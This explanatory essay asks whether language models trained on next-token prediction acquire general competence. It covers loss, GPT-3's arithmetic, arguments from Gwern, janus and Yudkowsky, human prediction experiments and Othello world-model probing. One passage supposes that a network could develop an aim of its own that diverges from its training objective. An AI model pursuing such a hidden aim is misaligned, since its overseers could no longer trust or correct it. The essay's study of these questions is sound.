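# Do language models learn general capabilities beyond their training objective?

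## What is a language model trained to do, and what would count as going beyond it?

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to each piece of text that might come next. Developers train a neural network, a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values, on a very large body of writing and code, adjusting those values until the network gives high probability to the text that actually follows. Systems built on such networks now hold conversations, write software and prove theorems, though nobody wrote a separate program for each task. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), the chief scientist of the AI company OpenAI, describes AI development as mostly harnessing the intelligence that comes out of one simple process, training a predictor on a great deal of data. Critics call this "glorified autocomplete", one of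 the slogans that Lin (2026) collects in *Six misconceptions about large language models*. The two camps disagree about the evidence, and they also tend to mean different things by an ability that goes "beyond" prediction.

### Predicting the next token

Software first splits text into tokens. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and a typical vocabulary holds tens of thousands of them (Hanada, 2026, *Deep Learning for Physicists*). Given a sequence of tokens, the network outputs the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. These probabilities add up to one and form a probability distribution over the next token. To produce text, a program picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the network again.

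Predicting one token at a time sounds like a very local business, but the probabilities multiply:

p(x₁, x₂, …, x_T) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

Here x₁ to x_T are the tokens of a text, and the bar means "given". A model that assigns a probability to every possible next token therefore also assigns one to every whole text, including every essay and proof.

Training needs a score for these predictions. In an example from Raschka (2026), *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the network sees "I really like" and is scored only on the probability it gave to the true next token, "chocolate". The penalty is minus the logarithm of that probability. With logarithms to base 2, the penalty is 1 bit for a probability of 0.5, 2 bits for 0.25, and almost 10 bits for one in a thousand. If the network is certain of the right token, the penalty is zero. The average penalty over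 all the tokens of a text is the predictive loss, also called "cross-entropy" or "log loss". Engineers often use natural logarithms, which changes only the unit. They also often report perplexity, which converts the average loss back into a number of options. A loss of 2 bits per token is a perplexity of 4, the uncertainty of a blind choice among four equally likely tokens.

Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence* that a compression program with access to the model can store each token in about as many bits as the model's loss on that token, measured in bits. The total loss on a long text is therefore within a couple of bits of the compressed file's size. This is why Pachocki can treat "predictor" and "compressor" as synonyms.

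How low can the loss go? Write p for the distribution that the text really follows and q for the model's. For any token, −log q = −log p + log(p/q). Averaging both sides over the text gives

expected loss = H(p) + D(p ‖ q)

The term H(p) is the entropy of the text, the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because writers do not always continue the same words in the same way. The term D(p ‖ q) is the divergence of the model from the true distribution, the extra loss in bits from having the wrong probabilities. It is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. Suppose that after "The coin came up", half of all texts continue with "heads" and half with "tails". A model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 1 bit, all of it entropy. A model that gives "heads" 0.75 and "tails" 0.25 has an average loss of about 1.21 bits, and the additional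 0.21 is divergence.

With the data fixed, training can lower only the divergence. Nobody knows the exact entropy of written language, so we can't tell from the loss alone how much further it could fall. The model is trained to predict text as people wrote it, including their mistakes. If half of all writers get a fact wrong, the ideal predictor gives the wrong version a probability of one half. Hanada lists this among the causes of hallucination, the confident production of false statements, because the objective favours plausible continuations whether or not they are true. Much of the optimistic case rests on a separate claim, that lowering the divergence forces a network to understand what the text is about.

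The pushing itself is gradient descent. The network starts with random parameters (the adjustable values), and its first predictions are worthless. For each batch of text a computer works out the loss and then, for every parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. It moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ ← θ − ε · ∂J/∂θ

where θ is the parameter, J the loss and ε the size of the step. Then it takes the next batch. An algorithm by the name of backpropagation makes this affordable. For a network with a million parameters, Hanada notes, testing them one at a time would take about a million runs of the network per step, while backpropagation needs one sweep forward and one back. Nothing in the procedure mentions grammar or arithmetic. It favours a change that makes the network better at adding only in so far as sums turn up in the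 data and the right digits get a higher probability.

### Objective, procedure, network, system

The statement "It just predicts the next token" can be about any of four things, and switching between them causes a lot of confusion.

The training objective is a formula for the average predictive loss over the data. The training procedure is the gradient descent that engineers run on a particular corpus, with a particular network design, for as long as the budget allows. It may not reach the lowest possible loss, and it may be more likely to reach one set of parameters than another with the same loss. The trained network is the result, a fixed set of parameters that turns text into probabilities through whatever internal steps worked during training. The deployed system is the product people use, which combines the network with much other software.

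A language model's training objective reveals very little about the model. Long before neural networks became dominant, Claude Shannon described the n-gram model, which predicts a word by counting which words followed the previous few words in a corpus. Hanada shows its weakness with the words "London is the biggest city in". A version that looks back only two words uses just "city in" and may well continue with "India". Yet no other model limited to two words of context can achieve a lower loss on the corpus used for counting. Both this n-gram model and the largest network in use today can be described as "only trained to predict the next word", so that description doesn't distinguish them.

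What the system can do also depends on the software around the network. This software chooses tokens from the distribution, and always choosing the most likely one gives flatter prose than sampling more freely. Lin argues that the bland assistant voice comes more from such settings and from later training than from prediction itself. The software may also run some of the network's output as commands and feed the results back in as new text. One example in Lin is GeneGPT, which connected Codex, an OpenAI model for code, to the online databases of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information. It scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, where language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Codex was still predicting the next token at every step, but a description of that objective would not have led anyone to expect the score.

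### Base models and assistants

A network that has been trained only on prediction is called a base model, and it doesn't work well as an assistant. When asked a question, it may continue with a list of similar questions, because many web pages do. Developers therefore continue with post-training. They first fine-tune the base model on instructions paired with good responses. One early effort used about a million such pairs, while a later one needed only 1,000 well-chosen ones. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, each output receives a score called the reward, and the training procedure makes high-scoring outputs more probable. The reward can come from a second model that has learned to imitate human preferences, or from a check on, for example, whether the answer to a mathematical problem is correct. Post-training changes the same parameters that prediction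 training set, so Lin is right to insist that it isn't a separate filter over an unchanged model.

The assistants in use in 2026 have had both kinds of training, so their abilities are poor evidence of what prediction does alone. The later training can add a lot. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same predictive loss before post-training but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that predictive loss measures the raw model and does not depend on that later stage. Raw models are also still improving. OpenAI has published the loss of 13 of its base models on a fixed sample of its own code, and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining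 loss*, calculate that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

### GPT-3 and the tasks nobody trained for

Before 2020, researchers usually got a language model to do a task by fine-tuning it on thousands of labelled examples. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, skipped this step. They trained GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. To set a task, they wrote a prompt containing worked examples, typically between 10 and 100, followed by a new case, and let the model predict what came next. GPT-3's weights stayed fixed after training, so anything new it learned about the task came from the prompt, which is called in-context learning. On a set of factual questions, an earlier model had answered 4% correctly this way, and GPT-3 answered about 30%.

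GPT-3's arithmetic drew particular attention. With examples in the prompt, it correctly answered every two-digit addition in the test, 80% of three-digit additions and 94% of three-digit subtractions. Its accuracy fell to about a quarter at four digits and a tenth at five. A version with 13 billion parameters solved only half of the two-digit problems. The larger model might have memorised the answers, so Brown and colleagues searched the training data for the three-digit problems and found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. The search covered only two ways of writing a problem, so it would have missed others, such as a column of figures in a set of accounts. GPT-3's mistakes are perhaps better evidence against memorisation, because it often failed to carry a 1, which looks more like a calculation error than faulty recall.

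"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" also reports results on invented tasks that the web was unlikely to contain. In one, GPT-3 had to recover a word that had random punctuation or spaces inserted between its letters. It succeeded 8% of the time with only an instruction, 45% with one example and 67% with a hundred, so the examples clearly helped. It could not spell words backwards. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it did no better than chance.

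These are modest scores by the standards of 2026. They mattered because the model had been trained only to predict the next token, yet it could do these tasks when suitably prompted. Brown and colleagues did not claim to know whether the model was learning new tasks from the examples in its prompt or only recognising tasks it had met in training. They suspected that it learned to unscramble words from the examples, but were sure that it had learned to translate during training. They also expected pure prediction to run into limits, partly because the objective gives every token equal weight, regardless of its importance.

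### Three readings of "beyond the objective"

Did GPT-3's sums go beyond its training objective? That depends on which of three things one is asking.

On the loosest reading, a model goes beyond its training objective if it can do something nobody specifically trained it to do. Showing this requires a base model, a task, and some assurance that the developers did not aim any training at that task. GPT-3 met this standard in 2020. But this reading depends more on what the developers intended than on the loss. Web text contains many sums, and a network that adds correctly has a lower loss on them. In that sense, addition was part of the objective all along, although nobody had specified it.

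Showing that an ability holds up outside the training distribution, meaning the kind of data the model trained on in its actual proportions, is harder. Low loss cannot guarantee this, because the loss is an average over that distribution. Hanada gives the toy example of a collection of pet photographs that includes a few white dogs and no white cats. The rule "white means dog" works very well on those photographs but fails on the first white cat. GPT-3 got two-digit sums perfectly right and five-digit sums mostly wrong, which is equally consistent with a general method carried out badly and with a patchwork of narrower methods that are less reliable where examples are rare. Telling these apart takes some control over what the training data contained, which is hard to get with a corpus scraped from the web. Even for the scrambled words, the GPT-3 team could not be certain that nothing similar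 had appeared in the training data.

A model could also acquire abilities or aims that do not help lower the loss at all. A network that plans, for example, might come to plan towards an objective of its own. Hanada points out that training does not guarantee that such an objective matches the loss, because the two only have to agree on the training data. The standard comparison is with humans, whose taste for sweet food once helped them survive and reproduce but now mostly makes them overweight. Evidence for such an aim would be a situation in which the aim and the loss favour different outputs and the network follows the aim. For an assistant, the answer also depends on which training objective is meant. An assistant that declines to continue a hateful rant predicts web text badly, but it is doing what its post-training rewarded, so the refusal is not evidence of an aim of its own.

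People who think prediction produces general competence usually mean that models learn abilities the objective doesn't name. Many of them add that a model needs such abilities to reach low loss, which makes "beyond the objective" a slightly odd name for what they believe. Sceptics are usually asking about the training distribution. They can accept that GPT-3 does arithmetic and still want to know how models perform on inputs the training data don't cover. People who study whether AI systems will do what their designers want are the ones who mainly worry about models acquiring aims that don't serve the loss. Because these groups mean different things, an enthusiast can praise a model for learning only what helps it predict text, and a sceptic can dismiss it for the same reason, without contradicting each other.

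## Why might predicting text require general competence?

Predicting text might require general competence because text often records events in the world or the results of someone's reasoning. A chemist writes down how much product a reaction gave, and a student writes down the answer to a sum. Many tokens are easy to guess from the words just before them, but others depend on the events or reasoning that produced them. The most efficient way to predict those well may be to work out what the chemist saw or what the student calculated. If so, a network whose loss keeps falling must eventually contain something that does chemistry and arithmetic.

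*AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) compares two gaps in a text. The first is in a passage about a monkey called Genius, about whom the reader knows almost nothing, so any guess is weak. The second is in a geometry proof. A mathematician can tell from the sentence alone that the missing token must name a point, but not which one. Someone who knows geometry and has read the previous page can be nearly certain. Predicting a single token can therefore test whether the predictor followed the proof.

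*Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a more ambitious example. A student interviews a physics professor, who thinks in silence and then answers. The transcript contains only the answer, but predicting it requires working out how the professor understood the question and what physics they applied. A model that could predict a new answer the first time anyone gave it would have to reason about physics at least as well as the professor. The example shows what perfect prediction would require, but not whether training gets models close to it.

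Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, compared text to a shadow cast by causal processes. In his view, a system that gets better at predicting text is learning about the processes that produced it. Yudkowsky (2023) cites this idea with approval in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*.

### What remains after the easy tokens

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written just after GPT-3 appeared, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2020) described what this would look like over the course of training. An untrained model has a loss of 8 bits per character. Once it has learned that "e" is common, "z" is rare and spaces appear about every five characters, the loss falls to about 5 bits. Learning which words exist, along with punctuation and plurals, lowers it to 3 or 4, and the model generates correctly spelled gibberish. The loss drops below 3 as the model learns associations between words, such as "Jefferson"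 making "Washington" more likely. Sentences begin to make sense at around 2 bits, and somewhere between 1 and 2, a few sentences in a row can pass for human writing.

After that, further improvements barely change the average loss. Gwern's example is "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that doesn't understand pronouns and chooses between "he" and "she" at random loses one bit on that choice. The sentence has 73 characters, so the error adds only about 0.014 bits per character, although any human reader would notice it. Forgetting that a character died ten sentences ago adds far less. Gwern concludes that the last fractions of a bit are the valuable ones, because once a model has mastered spelling and word association, its remaining errors mostly involve common sense, logic and people's motives. The scaling hypothesis is that larger networks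 of the same simple kind, trained on more data, will keep making these small gains and become more intelligent as they do.

A network could memorise sums instead of learning to add, and Gwern concedes that memorising is easier at first. In the space that an adding procedure takes up, a network can probably hold tens of thousands of memorised answers. But there are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers and 8.1 billion pairs of five-digit numbers, while the procedure for adding them stays much the same size. With enough varied sums in the data, memorising them takes more space than learning to add. This supports the claim that modelling a process is the most compact way to predict its results. It doesn't prove that gradient descent will find the compact solution, because gradient descent takes small steps that lower the loss on the current batch and never compares the sizes of finished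 solutions.

### No ceiling at the level of the writers

*Simulators* (2022), by the pseudonymous researcher janus, argues that a model trained on human writing need not be limited to human ability. To predict every writer in the corpus well, the model needs the knowledge of all of them, such as one writer's Portuguese and another's organic chemistry. It can also learn from everything the texts jointly imply about the world, which is more than the most capable writer knows. janus argues that, in the limit, a model whose loss on new text keeps falling must learn every pattern in language, including common-sense reasoning and the pursuit of goals, and could play any character who appears there. janus explicitly sets aside whether current methods can approach that limit.

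Yudkowsky, an AI safety theorist, adds cases in which predicting a text is harder than writing it. In one, each row of a web page lists the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. Whoever made the page picked primes such as 89 and 97 and multiplied them, but a model reading from left to right sees 8,633 first and has to factor it. With 300-digit primes, a predictor that can't factor the product loses nearly 1,000 bits on every row. The difficulty comes entirely from the order of the columns, since a model that saw the primes first would only have to multiply them. His second example is a list of hashes, each followed by the text that produced it. A hash function turns a text into a short scrambled code that is easy to compute but designed to be extremely hard to reverse.

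An imitator has a much easier task than a predictor here, because it can choose its own primes, multiply them and produce a row that looks just like the others. Yudkowsky compares this with generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces samples and a second tries to tell them from real ones. A plausible row is enough to fool the second network, whereas the predictive loss depends on how much probability the model gives to the particular row on the page.

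Predicting text can take more skill than writing it. A pupil who adds 47 and 38, forgets to carry the 1 and writes 75 needs no skill to make this error. But a predictor that gives "75" a high probability has to know something about how addition works and how this pupil gets it wrong. Yudkowsky compares such a predictor to an actress who can play an error-prone person without being as error-prone herself. Predicting the results section of a scientific paper is also hard, because the model has to put a probability on the result from the text alone, whereas the scientists learned it by running the experiment. A network also has to predict each token of a poem within the fixed number of steps its layers allow, even if the poet spent an hour on a few lines.

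Yudkowsky infers from these cases that the training task is harder than being an actual human, and calls this "naked mathematical truth". Several readers accepted the examples but disputed the inference. In a reply to *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one reader agrees that human intelligence isn't the upper limit for predicting internet text, but calls some of the reasoning confused, because being human also has no top score. Predicting what one's own retina will register next, for example, is as open-ended as predicting text. Comparing the difficulty of two tasks therefore requires a standard of performance for each, and "well enough to get by as a person" is a much lower standard than "almost perfectly". Another reader objected to the title because it describes what the trained networks are, while the examples concern the task that GPTs train on.

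Another objection in the same discussion matters more for the general argument. The lowest possible loss is a poor guide to the loss that a particular network will reach, which depends on its size and design. Yudkowsky's defenders replied that the post's argument only requires that a network with roughly human abilities could still lower its loss by becoming more capable. The primes, the hashes and the pupil's mistakes all suggest that it could. The critics mostly grant this, and it is enough to refute the idea that training on human data limits a model to human ability. But the table of primes also shows that a network may not learn a skill even when the skill would greatly reduce its loss. Few skills would save more bits per row than factoring 600-digit numbers, and Yudkowsky takes it as obvious that GPT won't learn to do it.

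### How much is a skill worth?

Most useful skills are less hopeless than factoring and also less well rewarded. Take one that matters at a single token in every 10,000. Without the skill, the network gives the true token a probability of 0.1, and with it 0.9. At that token the saving is

log₂(0.9 / 0.1) = log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits

Averaged over all the text, it comes to 3.17 / 10,000, or about 0.0003 bits per token.

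Training gives a model a real but weak incentive to learn the rare skill. Over the 300 billion tokens on which GPT-3 trained, the skill would come up 30 million times and save about 95 million bits, or 12 megabytes of compressed text. Suppose a minor improvement, perhaps in predicting commas, raises the probability of the true token from 0.500 to 0.505 at one token in five. That saves about 0.0029 bits per token on average, nine times as much as the rare skill, so it would be easier to notice on the loss curve.

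Gradient descent partly corrects this imbalance. Before a network outputs probabilities, it gives each token a raw score. The push on the true token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network already gives that token, so the push is nine times as strong at 0.1 as at 0.9. As the network learns to predict easy tokens, they contribute less to each update, and hard tokens, including those that nobody could predict, make up a larger share. For example, the ideal probability for "heads" after "The coin came up" is 0.5, and even at that probability every new example pushes the score up or down at half strength. These pushes cancel out over time, but they add noise to each batch, and the network has to learn rare skills despite that noise.

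Experiments on small networks suggest that this kind of ambiguity itself makes prediction harder to learn. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) reports that, among contexts that occur equally often in the training data, small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, did worse on those that more tokens could plausibly follow. Performance was measured by divergence from the true distribution, so the unavoidable entropy of such contexts doesn't explain the result. Giving the networks wider internal representations, or training them on the full distribution to remove sampling noise, helped considerably when many continuations were possible but barely at all when only one was.

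Gwern had doubts of this kind before GPT-3 and lists them in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. The argument from prediction seemed "logically impeccable" but unconvincing. Gwern thought that logical reasoning might leave so weak a trace in text that learning it would take more text than exists, or that networks might use all their capacity on surface patterns and facts. GPT-3's performance changed Gwern's mind, so even the argument's best-known advocate relies on results more than on logic.

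nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, locates the weak point precisely. This blogger, who had used each new GPT model as it came out, accepted that loss would keep falling with more computation and data, that it might fall all the way to the entropy of text, and that a perfect predictor would have a large fraction of all human capabilities. It would, for instance, be able to write a textbook on étale cohomology, a difficult branch of mathematics. The disagreement was about speed. The abilities that people care about might lie in the very last sliver of loss above the entropy, in a difference so small that nobody could tell it from noise in the test data. In that case the loss could fall smoothly for a very long time without producing them.

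nostalgebraist also thought that predictive loss makes for generalists of a mediocre kind. Because it punishes very bad predictions so heavily, extra capacity goes first to whatever the network does worst, and the network becomes passable at everything before it excels at anything. The essay accordingly forecast that larger models would be more reliable versions of GPT-2 and not smart in any new way. That forecast has aged badly, and by the time of publication its author no longer endorsed every claim in the draft. It doesn't follow that low loss alone did the work, since the systems that overtook the forecast had also been through reinforcement learning. The premise that loss would keep falling has held up well, as the base models that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed show.

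*Minimizing Loss ≠ Maximizing Intelligence* extends the worry about capacity into a general argument against training by prediction. A network trained to predict the moves in every recorded game of chess would learn to play well, but also to play badly, to imitate each player's habits and to favour the openings that were fashionable in a given decade. The game records take up several gigabytes, while Stockfish, a chess program that beats every human, fits into 3 or 4 megabytes. By this estimate, less than a thousandth of the information in the data is about winning, and the proportion would be smaller still in most other subjects. People, by contrast, ignore most of what they perceive. The essay predicts that newer models of this kind will hardly improve on their predecessors at complicated new games.

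The waste is real, but the comparison with Stockfish exaggerates it. Stockfish can be small partly because it searches through huge numbers of positions while it plays, which a network predicting a move in one pass can't do. Predicting bad chess also draws on knowledge of good chess. Players often overlook strong moves in predictable ways, and a model that sees the strong move is better placed to predict the oversight, just as a model that can carry the 1 is better placed to predict the pupil's 75. A commenter on the essay adds that developers can tolerate inefficiency because they train models with far more data and computation than any human brain gets. The essay concedes that enough data and computation could make up for the waste, and doesn't claim to prove that they won't. A model that uses capacity on trivia needs more resources to become competent, but it needs fewer extra resources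 if much of the trivia relies on the same computations as the useful skills.

### People as a yardstick

Gwern proposed human performance as a benchmark for when this argument should hold. Gwern estimated that people can predict English at about 0.7 bits per character, and asked how anyone could deny that a model understands if it did as well as a person on every string of text. The estimate is near the bottom of the range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits that Claude Shannon published in 1951, after asking people to guess upcoming characters. However, Shannon was trying to estimate the entropy of English, not to measure how well people predict it.

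Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, compared people and models on the same test. Sixty participants guessed each next token in random passages of web text, seeing the right answer after each guess. They made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time. GPT-3 scored 56% on the same data, and a model with only 125 million parameters beat every participant. Practice didn't help much. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, which took roughly five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

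Guessing the likeliest token isn't quite what models train to do, so a second experiment estimated people's perplexity. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens. But people can say how much likelier one candidate is than another, and those ratios are enough in principle. If r(x, y) is how many times likelier a person finds x than the true token y, then the probability that the person gives to y is

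h(y) = 1 / Σₓ r(x, y)

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. The experimenters kept the number of questions manageable by drawing the rival candidates from a small GPT-2 model and correcting for how often that model would produce them. People again did worse than small language models. This result is the shakier of the two. Players could choose among only eleven levels of confidence, from 1% to 99%, some found the scoring hard to understand, and the method penalises anyone who is bad at putting numbers on their confidence.

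Having to predict tokens also handicapped the players. The gap in accuracy shrank considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues kept only the tokens that are whole words, 62% of the total. Critics went further and argued that the network and the players had not done the same task. The network receives tokens directly and has trained on billions of them, while a player has to read a screen, work an unfamiliar interface and report a guess consciously, after a few hours of practice at most. The critics compared this to measuring human ability at Go by testing people who had just learned the rules, and added that a brain may well predict words better than its owner can report. Defenders of the comparison replied that a calculator does arithmetic better than people even though it never has to read the question. The critics have a point if the aim is to learn about brains, but their objection makes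 little difference to the argument about competence.

GPT-3 predicted web text with nearly twice the players' accuracy but still wrote less coherently than they could. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that writing well requires finding one good continuation, while predicting well requires assigning the right probability to every possible continuation, including choices of style and rare names that no reader would care about. Predicting better than people on average is also a much weaker condition than Gwern's, which was to match them on every string. A model can have the better average because it predicts names and stock phrases well, yet do much worse than people on the one token that requires thought.

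Memory seems to account for much of models' lead over people at predicting text. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2026) reviews how well models' predictions match the time that readers spend on each word. Until about 2022, models that predicted text better also matched readers better. Then the relationship reversed, because models had begun to predict text better than readers do. The difference is greatest for words such as proper names. After "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a model predicts "Tupelo", but many readers don't know the city. An English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of twelve, while Meta trained Llama 3 on as many as 15 trillion. Models can also copy a passage from thousands of words earlier almost perfectly, which people can't do. Recalling facts and copying text both lower the loss,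 and neither has much to do with the reasoning that Gwern expected to find in the last fractions of a bit. We therefore can't tell from a model's average loss how much of that reasoning it has learned.

### What people write, and what is true

Even a network that reached the lowest possible loss would have learned what people write, which isn't always true. The two agree for "5 + 4 =" but not for "The cure for Alzheimer's disease is". The people who wrote the training data don't know a cure, so the most likely continuation says that none exists yet or advertises a supplement. A network that had somehow worked out the cure would usually increase its loss by stating it. Framing the prompt as a medical textbook from 2050 doesn't solve the problem, because most text on today's web that claims to come from 2050 is fiction, and a good predictor would continue it as fiction. A half-trained network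 might even overgeneralise from careful writers and get something right that most people get wrong, and training it further to predict better would then teach it the common mistake.

This objection applies more to what a predictor outputs than to what it may have learned. nostalgebraist remarks that much of predicting text is working out which abilities not to show, because the current writer lacks them. But a network that understood Alzheimer's disease better than any doctor would predict the results of drug trials more accurately, and so have a lower loss on papers that report them. Training can therefore favour knowledge that the network would rarely state, but only if that knowledge helps predict some text in the corpus. Eliciting it may take a very well-chosen prompt or further training.

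How much uncertainty even a perfect predictor is left with depends on the context it can see. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, argues that every task has a ceiling on reliability, set by how much of the uncertainty in the output the visible context can resolve. Majumdar divides the remaining uncertainty into a part that more context would remove and a part that belongs to the task itself. If a doctor's letter breaks off before the patient's blood pressure, the uncertainty about the reading is of the first kind, since the patient's chart would supply it. The title of an untitled poem is closer to the second. The distinction also clarifies Yudkowsky's example of a mind so powerful that it gives a 20% chance to the next nonsense word you make up. That mind may have read your entire social media history first. If so, some of its success would come from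 the extra context, and a network that saw only the sentence couldn't match it by being more intelligent.

Text may also fail to determine the circumstances in which people wrote it. A predictor could recover those circumstances only if the text were a sufficient statistic for them, meaning that it kept everything the original observations could reveal about them, and often it isn't. "It's cold in here" can be a complaint or a request to shut the window, depending on who was standing next to it. Distinguishing the two can improve prediction if the text later mentions somebody getting up. But if every possible text x has the same probability in situation s as in situation s′ (p(x | s) = p(x | s′) for all x), the loss is the same whichever situation the network assumes, and more text of the same kind will never help tell them apart.

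*A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) examines how far form alone can reveal what speakers mean, for any system and any amount of text. It notes that the most capable models no longer learn from text alone, because human feedback in post-training supplies information about successful communication that raw text lacks. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) treats text as a compressed and indirect record of processes in the world, and predicts that models trained on it will be stronger on abstract, relational and causal matters than on exact quantities or on how things look and feel. That seems plausible, because people often write down that one thing caused another but seldom record physical details such as how hard they gripped a cup.

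These gaps limit what a predictor can do with its knowledge, but they weaken the argument about text less than they may seem to. A model doesn't need to distinguish between two situations that never lead to different texts, either to predict text or to do the many jobs that consist of reading and writing. The difference matters once somebody asks the model to act in the room with the window. The limits also don't fall at human level, since a person with only the same transcript couldn't see the room either. People do better mainly because they can look around and try things out.

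Even a network with human skills could therefore lower its loss further by modelling the causes of text better, wherever the text carries information about them. But a strong incentive and an optimum beyond human ability don't guarantee that a real network, with limited capacity and a finite corpus, will reach human competence. The incentive is a good reason to look for models of the world inside trained networks, but establishing whether they exist requires examining the networks.

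## Do trained predictors model the things their text is about?

The best-known argument that trained predictors don't model the things their text is about comes from *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), by the linguist Emily Bender and her coauthor Alexander Koller. They distinguished the form of language, such as marks and sounds, from its meaning, which they defined as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. They argued that a system trained only on form can't learn meaning, however much text it gets, because its training data doesn't include what speakers intend. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable between two castaways and gets good enough at predicting their messages to impersonate one of them in small talk. Then a bear attacks the other castaway, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't help,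 because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with the things they refer to.

In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors gave this position its slogan when they called a language model a "stochastic parrot". They argued that a model stitches together pieces of language it has seen, based on how those pieces tend to combine and not on what they mean. Bender has not softened her position, and in *The AI Con* (2025) she and the sociologist Alex Hanna call such systems "synthetic text extruding machines".

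This position makes two claims, one about meaning and one about mechanism. The first is that a text-trained model's words don't refer to anything. The second is that the model predicts from "surface statistics", a long list of correlations between words that doesn't reflect the process that produced the text. One can accept the first and reject the second. Experiments on networks mostly test the second by looking for a world model, an internal representation of the things the data describes that the network uses to make predictions. Researchers use this term loosely. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, applies it to any learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics and helps with understanding, prediction or decisions. A world model in this sense can be incomplete and wrong in places.

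### Reading and rewriting a game board

Language describes too many things at once for a clean test, so *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Which moves are legal therefore depends on the changing colours of discs across the board. Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of up to 60 tokens naming the squares played. The network was never given the board or the rules, yet on new games its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Othello has four possible opening moves, and a second network was trained on games that used only three of them. Its error rate was still only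 0.02%, so it can't have been recalling whole games.

A network converts each token into a long list of numbers, its activations, which every layer revises. A probe is a small separate program that learns to read a chosen variable from these numbers. Li and colleagues trained probes to read whether each square was empty, black or white. At the best layer, the probes got 1.7% of squares wrong. On an untrained network they got about 25% wrong, which is a useful comparison because even an untrained network's activations carry some information about the moves.

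Probing alone proves little about how a network makes its predictions. The activations may contain information that has no effect on the output. A flexible probe may also do some of the calculation itself, since the list of moves is enough to work out the board. Intervention tests directly whether the network uses the information, by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes to match. Li and colleagues altered the activations until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour, let the network finish its calculation, and compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. They found an average of 0.12 errors per position, against 2.68 for the unaltered predictions. In another thousand cases, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. These cases are especially hard to explain by correlations between moves, because no legal game can reach the altered boards.

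The original probes needed some complexity. Simple linear ones, which only take weighted sums of the activations, got over 20% of squares wrong. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that this was because the probes had been looking for the wrong variable. The network doesn't track black and white. It tracks which discs belong to the player about to move, and a linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reads squares with up to 99.6% accuracy. A weighted sum is too simple to work out which discs have flipped, so the network must already have done so. Editing also became simpler. To change a disc, Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's direction d to the activations x:

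x ← x + α · d

This left 0.10 errors per position, about as few as the more elaborate method.

They also found that from about the middle of the game, the network often had the right list of legal moves in an earlier layer than the right board, which is unexpected if it works out the moves from the board. Late in a game most empty squares are legal moves, so a cruder rule may be enough. Editing the network's internal board still changed the predicted moves correctly in these positions, with 0.11 errors on average, so the network seems to use both the board and a shortcut.

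### Rhymes and line lengths

Othello is a small domain with exact rules, and the network was trained only on it. Language models are harder to examine, but researchers can look for features, which are directions in the activations that correspond to things or properties. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, review a feature from Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. It activates for descriptions in different languages and for pictures, and reaches its highest values only when the bridge is present in the input. When researchers forced the feature to ten times its usual maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude said that it was the bridge.

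Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, found that a later model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shares features between languages. When asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese, the model activates the same concept of largeness and then expresses it in the language of the question. Larger models share more of their features between languages, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice the proportion that a smaller model does. Counts of which words follow which would not produce this shared concept, because the Chinese and English questions have almost no tokens in common.

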